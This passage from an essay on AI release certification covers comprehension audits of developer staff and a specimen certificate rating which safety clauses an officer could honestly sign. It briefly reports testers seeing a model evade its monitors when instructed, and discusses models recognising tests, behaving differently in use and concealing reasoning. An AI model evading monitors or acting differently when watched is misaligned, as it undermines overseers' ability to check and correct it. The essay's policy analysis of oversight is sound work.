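Shared standards would help with the second problem. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It suggested defining thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the industry agreed on such a threshold, an officer could certify that her company had met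 a requirement it had not written alone. But perplexity measures general capability, so somebody would still have to work out how much monitoring models need at each level of capability.

### Auditing what the staff understand

A safety case is only as good as its writers' knowledge of the system. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would check this knowledge by questioning people instead of reviewing documents.

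An outside auditor would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study the code, experiments and records. The auditor would notify the team only when ready to schedule a meeting, which would take place soon enough to prevent cramming. In a session of perhaps 90 minutes, the team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

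The auditor would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company could not release any system that depended on the work until the team had fixed the problem, and a named executive would be responsible for making sure it did. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would not face discipline, because people who fear punishment would hide what they don't know.

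The arithmetic for audits is the same as for test runs. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A modest programme could therefore detect a company that had largely lost track of its work, but it could easily miss one badly understood component unless the auditors had other clues about where to look.

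Bodkin and colleagues deliberately do not expect staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands. This is the most important limit for a certificate, because a team could get full marks and still not know whether the model would misbehave in a new situation. By contrast, they note, the people who certify drug manufacturing and company accounts work with well-understood principles. They also consider it unreasonable to expect one named individual to answer for every aspect of a piece of work. The problem is worse for an officer who certifies a whole release, so she could sign for the audit's results but not for her own understanding.

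The proposal also has practical weaknesses. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. Few auditors have the expertise, and those who do depend on the developers for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, but neither has promised to let them examine what the staff understand.

### A specimen release certificate

The following certificate is for a hosted model like Astra, one that customers use through the developer's servers. An officer would sign it before launch, with the safety case attached. The right-hand column gives a judgement of what an informed officer at a leading developer could honestly sign at the end of 2026.

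| Clause | Could she sign it? |
|---|---|
| 1. I have read the safety case, the list of failed tests and every written objection from staff. | Today |
| 2. The released model is the version we tested, with the filters and tools listed here. This certificate lapses if we change any of them. | Today |
| 3. After reasonable inquiry, I know of no required test that we skipped and no material error in our published results. | Today |
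| 4. The safety case lists every assumption that I know it depends on, and I know of none that is false. | Today |
| 5. Independent auditors have confirmed that our staff understand each critical part of the training and safeguards. | With more evidence |
| 6. In ordinary use, the model will take a seriously harmful unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million runs. | With more evidence |
| 7. The model behaves no worse in use than it did in our tests. | With more evidence |
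| 8. This model is safe and will not cause or enable a catastrophe. | Not honestly |

Clauses 1 and 2 cover facts that the officer can check herself or have someone check in an afternoon. The last sentence of clause 2 would be burdensome, because a company that adds tools every few weeks would need a new certificate each time. A law might allow a shorter form for small changes, but it would have to define "small", and the definition should exclude a product such as dots.

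OpenAI's misconfigured health test shows why clause 3 needs its qualifier. An officer who had asked sensible questions on 3 September could have signed the clause truthfully without knowing about the mistake. Her company would have had to correct the certificate once it found out.

An officer can honestly sign clause 4 only if the company writes the assumptions to fit the evidence. An officer at OpenAI could not have signed it if the safety case assumed that Astra never evades its monitors, because testers had seen it do so when told to. She could have signed it if the case assumed that Astra does not evade them unless someone tells it to. That assumption would have looked weaker to readers, which is why the clause would be much less useful if the company kept its assumptions private.

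The only reason no executive can truthfully sign clause 5 yet is that nobody has done the audits. A developer that started the audits early in 2027 might be able to sign it for its most important components within a year, if enough of its staff passed.

To certify clause 6, the developer would need about three million clean runs that resembled ordinary use, and monitors good enough to notice a harmful action. Collecting those runs before launch would be very expensive, but after launch a model with 10 million runs a day would accumulate them in a little over seven hours. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of customers, and a law could take the same approach by requiring clauses 1 to 4 for a limited release and clause 6 before a general one. Early customers might be more careful than later ones, so their runs would be imperfect evidence. Even if clause 6 were true, it would allow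 up to ten harmful actions a day at that volume, and a legislator might reasonably want a stricter limit.

Clause 7 most needs research. A developer could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in samples of ordinary use, or suppress its awareness of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers tried to do with Sonnet 4.5. Both methods are imperfect, and the comparison is harder if the model conceals its reasoning. It is unclear whether the evidence will improve faster than models' ability to recognise tests, though the case of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it did not in 2026.

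More tests would not let an officer truthfully certify clause 8. It covers every use by every customer, including uses they have not thought of yet, and the developer has no well-understood barrier like the ones that keep a warhead from going off in a fire. The clause might turn out to be true, but an officer who had read the safety case would know that the company could not show that it was, so she would be claiming confidence she did not have.
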